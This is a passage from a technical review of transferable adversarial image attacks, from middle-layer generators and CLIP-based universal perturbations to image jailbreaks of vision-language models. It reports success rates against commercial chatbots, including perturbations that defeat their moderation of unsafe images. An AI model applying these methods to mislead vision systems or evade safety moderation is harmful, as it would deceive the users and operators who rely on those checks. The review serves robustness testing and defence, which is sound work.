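Zhang and colleagues also trained generators against different layers of each surrogate. With ResNet-152, which has four main stages of layers between its first convolution and its classifier, the best choice depended on the victim:

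| Victims | Best position of the attacked layer |
|---|---|
| Classifiers of small images | First stage |
| Classifiers of birds, cars or aircraft | Second stage |
| ImageNet networks | Last stage |

Perturbations that disrupted features in shallow and middle layers transferred better to new tasks, while those that disrupted deep layers transferred better between architectures trained on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that low-level features are more similar across image collections than high-level ones.

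The ablation also shows a gap in the threat model. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's task can't know which layer suits it, but Zhang and colleagues measured each layer's effect on the same tasks they use for their main results. Nakka and Alahi point out that such attacks need at least one held-out network to choose the layer.

### Results by task

The next table gives accuracies with VGG-16 as the surrogate. The figures for birds, cars and aircraft are averages over three victim models, built on ResNet-50, SENet154 and SE-ResNet101.

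| Task | Classes | No attack | Relativistic loss | Cosine loss | With random normalisation | With attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.8% | 66.4% | 57.4% | 52.8% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 74.3% | 32.4% | 22.5% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 77.6% | 72.9% | 69.5% | 67.6% | 70.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 96.0% | 92.2% | 90.4% | 88.0% | 91.8% |
| Birds | 200 | 86.9% | 67.7% | 47.9% | 42.5% | 39.5% |
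| Cars | 196 | 93.6% | 77.7% | 59.9% | 48.9% | 47.7% |
| Aircraft | 100 | 92.1% | 64.4% | 45.4% | 38.2% | 34.7% |

With random normalisation, accuracy fell from 93.78% to 52.81% on CIFAR-10 but only from 96.03% to 88.03% on SVHN. Zhang and colleagues report no random-noise control for these tasks, so some of the 8-point drop on SVHN may be what any disturbance of that size would cause.

The averages for birds, cars and aircraft combine victim models with very different accuracies. On cars with random normalisation, the ResNet-50 victim classified 20.6% of images correctly, while the other two each classified about 63% correctly.

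### Why some tasks resist

Zhang and colleagues offer two reasons why random normalisation works better than attention on the four tasks with small images. The victim networks for those tasks normalise their inputs with different constants than ImageNet networks use, and small images give coarser features. These differences may also make the tasks harder to attack in general.

Image size can't fully explain these differences, because CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN all have images of 32 by 32 pixels, yet the attack removed 44%, 72% and 8% of the victims' correct answers. The number of classes probably matters too. A classifier with 100 or 200 similar classes often gives its top two classes similar scores, so a small change in the features is enough to change its label. The digits in SVHN also differ from one another in overall shape, which a faint texture hardly affects. The STL-10 result is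 harder to explain. Its classifier lost only 13% of its correct answers, even though STL-10 has larger images than CIFAR-10 and similar classes of everyday objects and animals.

The victim networks probably started from ImageNet weights. *FACL-Attack* reports that the bird, car and aircraft collections have only about 6,000 to 8,000 training images each, which is very little for networks as large as SENet154. The victims also use ImageNet's normalisation constants, which fits this guess. If it is right, the attacker doesn't know the victim's task but has the data used to pretrain its early layers. Repeating the attack on a bird classifier trained from random weights would show how much this helps.

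The better surrogate depends on the target task, so an attacker who doesn't know the task can't tell which network to use. With attention, replacing VGG-16 with DenseNet-169 lowered the average accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft from 40.7% to 20.8%, but raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.2% to 71.7%.

Training against several surrogates at once is a partial answer. Zhang and colleagues used four together, again with attention, and attacked the SENet154 victims:

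| Surrogate | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.3% | 59.5% | 47.9% |
| DenseNet-169 | 29.3% | 40.9% | 13.6% |
| Both, plus VGG-19 and ResNet-152 | 18.5% | 39.0% | 25.4% |

Zhang and colleagues compare the group of four surrogates with VGG-16 alone, and the group always did better. But on aircraft, DenseNet-169 alone beat the group by 12 points.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the reverse direction, training a generator on 5,794 bird photographs with a bird classifier as the surrogate and using it on other tasks. The version with attention lowered the average accuracy of ImageNet networks from 74.2% to 37.2%. On CIFAR-10, no version of the attack brought accuracy below 82%. They take this as a reason to train on a large collection such as ImageNet. The number of images may not be the main problem, since Nakka and Salzmann found that about 5,000 ImageNet images worked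 nearly as well as the full set. The bird photographs also lack variety, and the experiment changed the surrogate as well as the training data.

### Separating frequency bands

*FACL-Attack* keeps the middle-layer loss but treats low, medium and high image frequencies differently. It separates them with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. It assumes that low frequencies (colour and gradual shading) and high frequencies (fine detail) vary between image collections, while medium frequencies carry shapes that stay recognisable.

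During training, the method first randomises the bands that it expects to vary:

x̃ = DCT⁻¹( DCT(x + ξ) ⊙ M )

Here ξ is random noise. The mask M leaves medium frequencies alone and multiplies each low or high frequency by a random number close to 1. The generator then perturbs x̃. Next, the method splits the clean and perturbed images into a medium band and a remainder, passes each part through the surrogate, and adds this term to the loss:

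cos( z_mid, z′_mid ) − cos( z_rest, z′_rest )

The z terms are middle-layer features of the clean images, and the z′ terms are those of the perturbed images. Minimising the expression pushes the medium-band features apart and keeps the others together, so the generator cannot lower it by changing only colour or fine detail.

### Adding text prompts

The same group later added the image-text model CLIP to the training. Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, reason that a text such as "a photo of a car" stands for many styles of car picture at once. Their attack combines the cosine loss on VGG-16 with a second loss computed from CLIP:

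|φ′ − τ′|² + max( 0, 1 − |φ′ − τ| )²

Here φ′ is CLIP's vector for the perturbed image, τ its vector for the text with the correct class, and τ′ its vector for a text with a wrong class. The method picks the wrong class by drawing 16 candidates at random and taking the one least similar to the clean image. All the vectors have length 1. The first term pulls φ′ towards τ′. The second pushes φ′ away from τ until the distance between them reaches 1, an angle of 60 degrees.

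The wording of the prompt made a modest difference. Average accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft was 51.1% with the cosine loss alone and 46.7% with a prompt that put "a photo of a" before the class name. It fell to 43.9% when Yang and colleagues replaced these words with 16 artificial word vectors fitted on a few labelled ImageNet images per class. But the method needs labelled training images and about 33 hours of training instead of 12.

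The size of the perturbation had a larger effect than the prompts:

| Budget | Cosine loss alone | With CLIP and learned prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 78.8% | 72.1% |
| 8 | 65.0% | 57.0% |
| 9 | 57.8% | 50.2% |
| 10 | 51.1% | 43.9% |

CLIP and the learned prompts are worth about one unit of budget to the attacker.

### Features learned without labels

The middle-layer features of an ImageNet classifier still depend partly on ImageNet's labels. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) instead uses two vision transformers trained without labels. DINO learned to give matching outputs for different views of the same picture, and MAE learned to fill in hidden patches. Wang and colleagues describe their attack, DSVA, as a joint cosine loss on DINO's features for overall structure and MAE's features for local texture. Features learned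 without labels might suit unknown tasks well, but their benchmark tests DSVA only on ImageNet-type images.

### One generator per neuron

*NAT* (Neuron Attack for Transferability) starts from a weakness of earlier middle-layer attacks. Nakka and Alahi found that the generators of Nakka and Salzmann and of Zhang and colleagues add nearly the same pattern to every image. The "jigsaw puzzle" examples suggested the same behaviour for the generator trained on paintings. In the attack of Nakka and Salzmann, 424 of the 512 channels in the attacked layer of VGG-16 hardly changed. The eight that changed most all responded to circular textures, which also filled the perturbed images. An attack like this depends on how strongly the victim model responds to one kind of texture.

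Nakka and Alahi therefore train each generator to change only one channel, which they call a neuron:

maximise | fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x′) |²

Here fⱼ is the response of channel j across the grid. They trained a generator for each of the 512 channels on about 3% of ImageNet, which took 15 minutes per generator. They then ranked the generators by how well each fooled DenseNet-121 and trained the best 40 on the full set.

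With k tries, the attacker makes k versions of each image, one with each of the k highest-ranked generators, and succeeds if at least one version works. In the accuracy figures, an image counts as correct only if the victim gets all k versions right.

| Victims | Measure | 1 try | 10 tries | 40 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional ImageNet networks | Fooling rate | 84.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
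| 18 hybrid or efficient ImageNet networks | Fooling rate | 53.6% | 74.1% | 79.1% |
| 9 classifiers of birds, cars or aircraft | Accuracy after attack | 40.9% | 18.0% | 12.4% |

Only the one-try column is comparable with the other methods, which each had a single try. In that column, *NAT* was weaker than the basic cosine attack against the ResNet-50 bird classifier, reducing accuracy to 36.5% compared with 32.7% for the cosine attack. It was stronger against the SENet154 version, where it reduced accuracy to 37.6% and the cosine attack reduced it to 53.0%.

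The selection step doesn't seem to give *NAT* much of an unfair advantage. When Nakka and Alahi ranked the generators on the surrogate itself, the average accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft after 40 tries was 14.6%, compared with 13.6% using DenseNet-121. Ranking on ResNet-152 gave 9.5%, but they warn that all these victims derive from ResNet designs, which may favour ResNet-152.

### How much the later methods gained

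The papers on frequency bands, text prompts and single neurons use the same nine classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, with VGG-16 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 10. Zhang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Nakka and Alahi report nearly identical results for the basic cosine attack (51.1%, 51.1% and 50.9%), so their figures can reasonably be compared. The table also includes GAMA, an earlier attack that uses CLIP.

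| Attack | Average accuracy, one try |
|---|---|
| Relativistic loss on the final layer | 69.9% |
| Cosine loss on a middle layer | 51.1% |
| Squared distance on a middle layer | 49.9% |
| GAMA | 48.6% |
| Frequency bands | 44.1% |
| CLIP with learned prompts | 43.9% |
| Cosine loss with random normalisation | 43.2% |
| Single neurons | 40.9% |
| Cosine loss with attention | 40.7% |

Moving from the final layer to a middle layer brought most of the improvement. The later methods beat the basic cosine attack, which their papers use as a baseline, but none beat the version with attention from the original 2022 paper. Its 0.2-point lead over the single-neuron attack is too small to be meaningful, since Zhang and colleagues found that results on one victim can vary by about 2 points between training runs. Still, the table shows no sign of progress on this test since 2022 when the attacker has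 only one try.

Changing the surrogate would have helped more. The attention version reached 20.8% with DenseNet-169, far below every figure in the table.

The later papers also leave out the hardest tasks, SVHN and STL-10, from their main tests on unknown tasks, which cover birds, cars and aircraft. These tests therefore don't show whether frequency bands, prompts or single neurons help where the original attack did badly.

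### Generators on common terms

Wang and colleagues compare seven generator-based attacks under the same conditions, using 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs and a perturbation budget of 16. They average the results over eight ordinary networks and five defended ones. The table shows success rates, so higher numbers now mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Year | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Average of 13 |
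|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naseer and colleagues (relativistic loss) | 2019 | 97.1% | 95.9% | 38.3% | 68.7% | 69.6% |
| Nakka and Salzmann (middle layer) | 2021 | 99.6% | 98.8% | 53.5% | 94.1% | 75.1% |
| ADA (attention maps) | 2022 | 71.7% | 75.9% | 18.1% | 39.5% | 44.1% |
| GE-AdvGAN (edited gradients) | 2024 | 68.1% | 79.8% | 18.1% | 27.0% | 52.2% |
| DiffAttack (diffusion model) | 2024 | 92.3% | 47.1% | 30.7% | 47.1% | 48.2% |
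| FAP (frequency components) | 2024 | 87.0% | 46.4% | 16.0% | 32.6% | 42.9% |
| DSVA (DINO and MAE) | 2025 | 68.0% | 89.3% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 58.5% |

All five attacks published after 2021 have a lower average success rate than the 2019 generator. Some have other aims, such as DiffAttack, which gives up some success to make the perturbation harder to notice. DSVA has the highest success rate on ViT, which suggests that transformer features help against that design, but it does worse than both older generators on Swin, another transformer.

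Wang and colleagues found the same problem in other families of attack. Several newer methods that modify the gradient do not beat VMI-FGSM, a 2021 method that steadies the gradient by sampling around the image. VMI-FGSM averages 52.7%, compared with 36.3% for AI-FGTM (2022) and 39.9% for AdaMSI-FGM (2024). Some methods that transform the image during optimisation also do not beat DEM, a 2020 method. They blame unfair comparisons, in which papers leave out strong baselines or compare a new method only with a weaker family.

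They also recommend saving perturbed images in an ordinary format such as PNG before testing them. Many studies pass unrounded pixel values straight to the victim model, which an attacker who uploads a file can't do.

Success rates from this benchmark don't carry over to other conditions. Nakka and Salzmann's attack reached 94.1% on Swin here, but Nakka and Alahi measured only 17.9% on a Swin network with VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10.

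The benchmark also doesn't test unknown tasks, because all its images resemble ImageNet's and its victims use ImageNet's classes. Its table of generators omits *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, *FACL-Attack*, *NAT* and the attack with learned prompts. Its ranking can't replace a test on another task either, because with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, the relativistic and middle-layer losses were level on ImageNet networks but 33 points apart on birds, cars and aircraft. Someone who tests a classifier for a specialised task should therefore attack it on images from that task. The cosine loss with attention and with random normalisation is a good starting point, using at least VGG-16 and DenseNet-169 as separate surrogates.

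## Public image-text models as a substitute for the victim's data

In the attacks on unknown tasks, the attacker disturbed features without knowing the victim's labels and so couldn't aim for a particular wrong one. An attacker who knows the names of the victim's classes can aim for one by using a public image-text model, which turns the names into a classifier. This attacker needs neither the victim's images nor a surrogate trained on them, because the public model learned what the classes look like from its huge web training set.

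### How CLIP turns names into a classifier

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. During training, the encoders receive batches of pictures with their captions and learn to make each picture's embedding more similar to its own caption than to the other captions. For picture j, the loss is:

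−log( exp(sⱼⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sⱼₖ / τ) )

Here sⱼₖ is the cosine similarity between picture j and caption k, and τ is a learned scale. A second term compares each caption with all the pictures in the same way.

To classify a picture as a hen or a barrel, a user encodes the picture and the texts "a photo of a hen" and "a photo of a barrel", then picks the text whose encoding is more similar to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled examples. Other groups have since trained many encoders in the same way on other web collections and published the weights.

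### Fitting a pattern from class names

UnivIntruder, an attack by Xu and colleagues, uses CLIP to make a targeted universal perturbation. It needs the victim's class names and image size, and a public image collection with its own class names. The victim's class names can be inexact. Rephrasing them, such as "heavy-duty lorry" for "truck", lowered the success rate by at most 5 points.

For each fitting image x, the method computes how the pattern v moves the image's embedding, and compares this with the differences between class names:

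D = E(x + v) − E(x)

Dₖ = T(class k) − T(class of x)

E is the image encoder and T is the text encoder. The cosine similarity between D and Dₖ is the logit for class k, and the attacker adjusts v to raise the target class's logit relative to the others.

The subtraction is meant to remove peculiarities of the fitting images, such as a blue tint throughout the collection. For example, suppose embeddings have two numbers, the target direction lies along the second, and the pattern adds 2 to that number. It moves one image from (4, 1) to (4, 3) and an image from another collection from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The perturbed embeddings have similarities of 0.60 and 0.95 with the target direction, so a loss based on them would depend on the collection. The change is (0, 2) for both images, and its similarity with the target direction is 1. In a real encoder the cancellation is only approximate, because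 a tint doesn't just add a constant to the embedding.

Before encoding a perturbed image, the method also rotates, shifts and rescales it slightly, sometimes flips it, and blanks out three random rectangles. The pattern therefore can't depend on exact pixel positions or on one small region. Xu and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn and measured targeted success on ImageNet networks at a perturbation budget of 32:

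| Version | ResNet | VGG | MobileNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 77.6% | 65.8% | 85.1% | 63.4% |
| Embeddings instead of differences | 66.8% | 45.1% | 70.7% | 48.7% |
| Target name only | 20.4% | 16.3% | 25.0% | 13.6% |
| No random transformations | 2.4% | 0.4% | 11.5% | 6.5% |

The subtraction, the part designed for foreign images, matters least. Removing it changed the success rate on CIFAR-10 by at most 1.5 points.

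Xu and colleagues reduced the size of the public collection they used against CIFAR-100 networks and found that the subtraction helped more when there were fewer images. They did not swap one public collection for another while keeping the victims the same, so their experiments don't show how closely the public images must resemble the victim's.

### Success on four datasets

The best-known results of UnivIntruder, 85.1% on ImageNet and 99.4% on CIFAR-10, are each for the single most vulnerable victim at a budget of 32:

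| Victims' task | Target | Fitting images | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ship | Tiny-ImageNet | 87.1% (VGG-19) | 96.5% | 99.4% (ViT-B/16) |
| CIFAR-100 | Bicycle | Tiny-ImageNet | 85.0% (ShuffleNet) | 94.5% | 98.2% (ViT-L/32) |
| Caltech-101 | Barrel | ImageNet | 71.6% (Wide ResNet-101) | 85.8% | 92.1% (MobileNet) |
| ImageNet | Hen | ImageNet-21K without ImageNet's classes | 27.5% (Swin-S) | 67.1% | 85.1% (MobileNet) |

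These rates are far above chance, since the ImageNet networks that Xu and colleagues checked labelled at most 0.2% of images "hen" without the perturbation. But a budget of 32 is large. Ten volunteers could see most of the perturbations at that size, although they called only a third of the images abnormal. At a budget of 16, the average rate on ImageNet fell to 30.4%, and to about 13% on the two families of transformers.

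CLIP worked about as well for the attacker as a surrogate model trained on the victim's own data. UnivIntruder, which uses CLIP, had an average attack success rate of 69.7% at a perturbation budget of 32 and 30.4% at 16. The strongest rival method, which used an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, averaged 66.9% and 28.5% over the same families of networks. When Xu and colleagues replaced the rival method's ResNet-50 with CLIP, its success rate at a budget of 32 fell to 28.2%, so the attacker needs a method suited to CLIP as well as access to the model.

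This comparison used only "hen" as the target. With "Labrador retriever", UnivIntruder's average on ImageNet was 23.0%, compared with 64% to 69% for the other three targets tested. On CIFAR-100, the average was 40.5% for "road" and 93.6% for "bicycle". A tester who tries only one target could therefore badly misjudge the risk.

The fitting images resembled the victim's data more closely in some of the four tests than in others. Tiny-ImageNet, for example, contains cats, dogs and cars, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. The CIFAR-10 network behind the 99.4% figure also started from public pretrained weights.

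Class names are a poor substitute for images when the web has little information about what the named things look like. To attack a classifier of 83 celebrities' faces, Xu and colleagues fitted the pattern on photographs of other people. One picture of each celebrity worked better than the names, and four pictures of each gave a success rate above 90%. For specialised classes, the attacker may need a few images like the victim's.

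### Many surrogates and one pattern

X-Transfer, the attack of Huang and colleagues, needs no class names for its untargeted version. It minimises the cosine similarity between an image's embeddings with and without the pattern:

cos( E(x + v), E(x) )

This loss resembles the middle-layer loss of *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, but it is computed on the encoder's final output and is used to optimise a single perturbation for all images. A targeted version instead maximises the similarity between the perturbed image and a text the attacker writes.

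A pattern fitted on one encoder may exploit that encoder's quirks, so Huang and colleagues draw on pools of 16, 32 or 64 public encoders. Computing gradients for all of them at every step would be slow. The method therefore uses only 4, 8 or 16 at a time, choosing those with the highest scores:

Rᵢ + √( 2 ln n / nᵢ )

Rᵢ is a running average of the loss on encoder i, which is high if the pattern still works poorly on that encoder. The second term is a bonus that is larger for encoders the method has rarely chosen. Here nᵢ is the number of times the method has chosen encoder i, and n is the total number of choices. After 100 choices, an encoder chosen 4 times gets a bonus of 1.52 and one chosen 25 times gets 0.61.

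Choosing one encoder per step from the pool of 16 worked about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 days on a graphics processor instead of 8 days. The scoring rule used to choose the encoder added little, with an average success rate of 69.2%, compared with 66.9% for random choices from the same pool.

Huang and colleagues define success as the relative loss of performance, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. The next table shows results at a budget of 12, averaged over nine CLIP encoders that are not in the pools:

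| Encoders in the pool | Eight image collections | ImageNet | Traffic signs | Finding the right caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 31.2% | 72.3% | 42.3% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 56.0% | 89.3% | 63.7% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 62.8% | 88.6% | 70.1% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 63.4% | 89.4% | 71.8% |

The best earlier universal pattern in the comparison averaged 51.6%. On CIFAR-100, the pattern from the largest pool reached 97.8%, but that figure probably overstates the danger. CLIP enlarges CIFAR's 32-pixel images to 224 pixels, the size of the pattern, so the pattern can contain much finer detail than the original images could.

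Traffic signs are a different distribution from ImageNet, but the victim models are general encoders trained on web images, not networks trained on traffic signs. The results therefore show that one perturbation works on many kinds of image, but not that it would fool a classifier trained specifically on one of those kinds.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the fitting images by replacing ImageNet with MSCOCO, a smaller collection of everyday scenes. With the pool of 16, this lowered the average success rate from 69.2% to 65.4%. The rate fell slightly even on the caption test, which uses MSCOCO images (from 63.7% to 61.9%). As with the universal perturbations fitted on proxy photographs, fitting on the same collection as the test images helped little.

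The surrogates' training data had a clearer effect on how the pattern looks. Patterns from the ordinary pools look like buildings mixed with nonsense text. Encoders fine-tuned on aerial photographs produced patterns that look like aerial photographs, even when the fitting images came from ImageNet.

### What the scaling trend shows

Adding surrogate encoders helps, but less each time. Going from 16 to 32 encoders raised the average over the eight collections by 4.4 points, and going from 32 to 64 raised it by another 2.0. Some of this gain may come from which encoders were added rather than how many. The pool of 32 adds mainly medium-sized and large transformers, and the pool of 64 adds still larger ones, which are harder to fool.

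The larger pools also overlap more with the victims. None contains a victim, so by Huang and colleagues' definition the attack is black-box throughout. But the share of victims whose named training collection also trained a surrogate rises from two of nine to three and then four:

| Victim | Named training data | Smallest pool with a surrogate trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| EVA02-E/14 | LAION-2B | 16 |
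| ViT-H/14 CLIPA | DataComp | 16 |
| ViT-B/16 SigLIP | WebLI | 32 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | MetaCLIP | 64 |
| Five OpenAI encoders | WebImageText | None |

Some surrogates are also closely related to a victim. For example, the largest pool includes EVA02-E/14-plus, which was trained on the same LAION-2B collection as the victim EVA02-E/14. OpenAI's encoders share no named collection with any surrogate, but all these collections come from the web and may contain many of the same pictures. A tester could estimate the effect of known overlap by comparing how much the larger pools improve attacks on the five OpenAI encoders with how much they improve attacks on the other four victims.

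Huang and colleagues also tested perturbations with a penalty on their total length instead of a fixed limit on each pixel. Average success rose even more steeply as the pool of encoders grew, from 74.0% to 82.9% and then 89.7%. But they also reduced the penalty at each step, from 0.025 to 0.020 and then 0.015, which allows larger perturbations, so we can't tell from these results how much the extra encoders contributed.

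### Models that describe images

Many vision-language models, which answer in text about a picture, consist of an image encoder, a language model and a small network that connects them. Huang and colleagues applied their patterns to four open models of this type. The table shows how much the quality of captions for MSCOCO photographs fell:

| Model | Pool of 16 | Pool of 32 | Pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
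| OpenFlamingo-3B | 39.6% | 47.1% | 53.3% |
| LLaVA-7B | 21.0% | 24.2% | 29.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 23.2% | 24.6% | 28.6% |
| BLIP2 | 44.8% | 52.9% | 64.1% |

The patterns transfer to models with a different task, though less strongly than to CLIP encoders. On one set of questions about photographs, MiniGPT-4 lost only 4% of its accuracy. Targeted patterns could also put false content into captions. When the target text was about a flying shark, LLaVA described an image of a city at night as having a shark above it.

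### Why image jailbreaks failed to transfer

A larger study of similar models had found almost no transfer. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models, looking for a single image that makes a model answer any harmful request. Their objective has no perturbation budget, so the attacker had more freedom than in the experiments above.

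Every optimised image jailbroke the model it was made for, usually within 500 steps, but no other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tried victims that were nearly copies of the surrogate. They had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, score how harmful and helpful the answers were:

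- When the victim had the same starting weights but some extra training data, the score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. It was about 87.5% on the surrogate.
- When the victim was the same model after three passes through the training data instead of one, the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack.
- When the victim had the same starting weights but its training had two stages instead of one, the image had no effect.

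Attacking eight such near-copies together gave almost the maximum score on a ninth, unless that was the two-stage model. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that their failed attempts don't prove that transferable attacks are impossible.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* attributes the failures to the connecting network. It argues that attacks on a network's raw input can transfer, but attacks on its internal activations can transfer only if the networks arrange those activations similarly. In the simplest version of the argument, the second network is identical to the first except that its H internal dimensions are randomly rotated. A perturbation made for the first network's activations then has, on average, about √(2/(πH)) of its original effect on the second, or about 1.2% with 4,096 dimensions, and is as likely to hinder the attack as to help it.

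Experiments on the same family of models support part of this account. No two models had similar representations of the same pictures after the connecting network. The attack did transfer when it changed these representations directly, bypassing the image encoder and connecting network. Text jailbreaks also transferred, with success rates of up to 100% on some models outside the attacked pair.

The argument's weak point is that image jailbreaks change pixels, which are raw input by its own definition. Treating pictures as internal changes to a language model is only an analogy. If the analogy held for every image attack, X-Transfer should have failed on LLaVA, but it succeeded.

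The attacks' different goals may better explain why the results differ. X-Transfer changes what the image encoder detects. A connector that passes on the content of a real shark picture will probably also pass on a shark that the encoder wrongly detects. A jailbreak has to make the language model stop refusing, which no ordinary picture content does. The optimisation may therefore exploit quirks of one connector and one language model, and these change with further training. This would explain why sharing an image encoder didn't help. None of these studies tested both goals on the same surrogates and victims, so this explanation remains an inference.

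A tester should therefore treat the two risks separately. A model that resists transferred jailbreaks may still describe a perturbed image wrongly.

### Results on commercial services

Xu and colleagues tested image search services and chatbots with 100 perturbed images, using "hen" as the target and a perturbation budget of 16. They published the results in October 2025 but don't say when they ran the tests.

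| Service | Reported success | Named only the target |
|---|---|---|
| Google image search | 53% | – |
| Baidu image search | 84% | – |
| Taobao image search | 68% | – |
| JD image search | 79% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 16% |

These rates are higher than the 30.4% average on ImageNet networks at the same budget, but the scoring is more lenient. For the search services, results showing other birds or objects that resemble a hen count as successes. About 6% of ImageNet's classes are birds, so a few images might have counted as successes without any attack. For the chatbots, the first column includes answers that name both the hen and the real subject. In another 24% of cases, GPT-4o described the hen as an artificial overlay, and these count as failures.

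Tests from 2026 show that newer models are still vulnerable. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, fitted a separate perturbation for each image, using three public CLIP encoders and no queries to the victims while fitting. The aim was to make the model describe a different, chosen picture. These are the success rates they published in September 2026:

| Model | Budget 8 | Budget 12 | Budget 16 |
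|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 64.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 40.0% | 63.0% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53.0% | 67.0% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.0% | 72.0% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59.0% | 71.0% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.0% | 67.0% | 79.7% |

An attack counts as successful if a language model rates the similarity between the victim's descriptions of the perturbed image and the chosen picture above 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1. A partly correct description can therefore count, but this rarely happens by chance, since the weakest attack in the comparison had an average success rate of 0.6% on ten commercial models. An earlier attack with the same three encoders averaged 36.2% on these models and the new one averaged 77.1%, so testing with only the earlier attack would have greatly underestimated their vulnerability.

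Nie and colleagues also found that letting a model reason for longer did not reliably protect it. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort. In a moderation test, GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unsafe images without the attack but only 9.1% with it. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share detected fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) gives further examples on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one, all three models describe a picture of a pizza as a scene with elephants. Selected examples like these show that an attack can work, but not how often it does.

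In both 2026 studies, the attacker already has the image to perturb, so the results provide little evidence about how well a perturbation fitted on images from another distribution would work. However, they show that an attacker can mislead current commercial models without any of the victim's training data, as long as public encoders trained on web images are available.

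## From photographs to paintings: victims fine-tuned from a public network

Classifiers of paintings usually start from public networks too. An attacker without any paintings can therefore use such a network as the surrogate, fit a perturbation on photographs, and add it to the paintings that the victim classifies. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* tested the opposite direction, from paintings to photographs. The attack's success depends partly on how much of the public network's weakness remains after fine-tuning.

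### Why painting classifiers start from photographs

Elgammal, Mazzone and colleagues (2018), in *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine*, trained networks to sort 76,921 paintings from the WikiArt website into 20 styles, such as Baroque and Cubism. Some networks started from random weights and others from ImageNet weights, with a new final layer for the 20 styles. The ImageNet weights raised accuracy by about 8 to 11 points:

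| Network | Random starting weights | ImageNet starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet with two added layers | 47.2% | 58.3% |
| VGG | 51.6% | 60.1% |
| VGG with two added layers | 55.2% | 62.8% |

Painting classifiers are fine-tuned from a public network mainly because labelled art is scarce. WikiArt was the largest public collection at the time, with about 80,000 images, compared with ImageNet's 1.3 million. Copyright limits what researchers can collect, and labelling styles requires experts. Even the best network in the study, a fine-tuned ResNet with 152 layers, classified only 63.7% of paintings correctly.

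The AlexNet trained only on paintings also had unusual first-layer filters. Elgammal and colleagues saw only one oriented-edge filter among them, for horizontal edges. This contradicts the claim that first layers contain oriented edges regardless of the training data. The filters may reflect too little training data, but they suggest that an art classifier trained from scratch shares less with a network trained on photographs than a fine-tuned one does.

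### What fine-tuning changes

The owner can retrain the whole network or only its last layer. In *Leveraging Computer Vision Application in Visual Arts*, Kvak (2022) trained only the top layer of an ImageNet ResNet50V2 on 17,537 paintings in 19 styles, leaving the public weights in every earlier layer unchanged. An attacker who downloads the same network can therefore compute exactly how a perturbation changes the victim's features, if both preprocess images the same way. The attacker lacks only the last layer, which turns the features into style labels.

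Full fine-tuning changes all the layers, but Ban and Dong (2022) found that it changed the higher layers more than the early ones, whose edge and texture features suit most kinds of picture. Their paper, *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, compared the weights of two ResNets and a vision transformer before and after fine-tuning.

In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) traced the weakness of fine-tuned networks to non-robust features inherited from ImageNet. These are image patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

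### The 2020 study of art media

Olague and colleagues trained classifiers on artworks from Kaggle, a data-science website, and tested them on WikiArt to simulate using them on a collection that other experts had compiled. Each classifier distinguished artworks in one medium, such as drawing, from unrelated background pictures.

They computed the perturbations on a fine-tuned AlexNet, using the fast gradient sign method. They then gave the perturbed artworks to the same AlexNet and to Brain Programming, a method that evolves image-processing formulas instead of training a neural network. These are the accuracies on WikiArt:

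| Medium | AlexNet, no attack | AlexNet, budget 8 | AlexNet, budget 32 | Brain Programming, no attack | Brain Programming, budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sculpture | 91.2% | 65.5% | 36.9% | 90.5% | 90.8% |
| Painting | 94.1% | 64.6% | 41.0% | 100% | 95.7% |
| Grey engraving | 98.6% | 75.1% | 54.6% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Colour engraving | 94.7% | 25.5% | 17.2% | 89.9% | 89.8% |
| Drawing | 86.7% | 57.2% | 32.7% | 94.1% | 94.5% |

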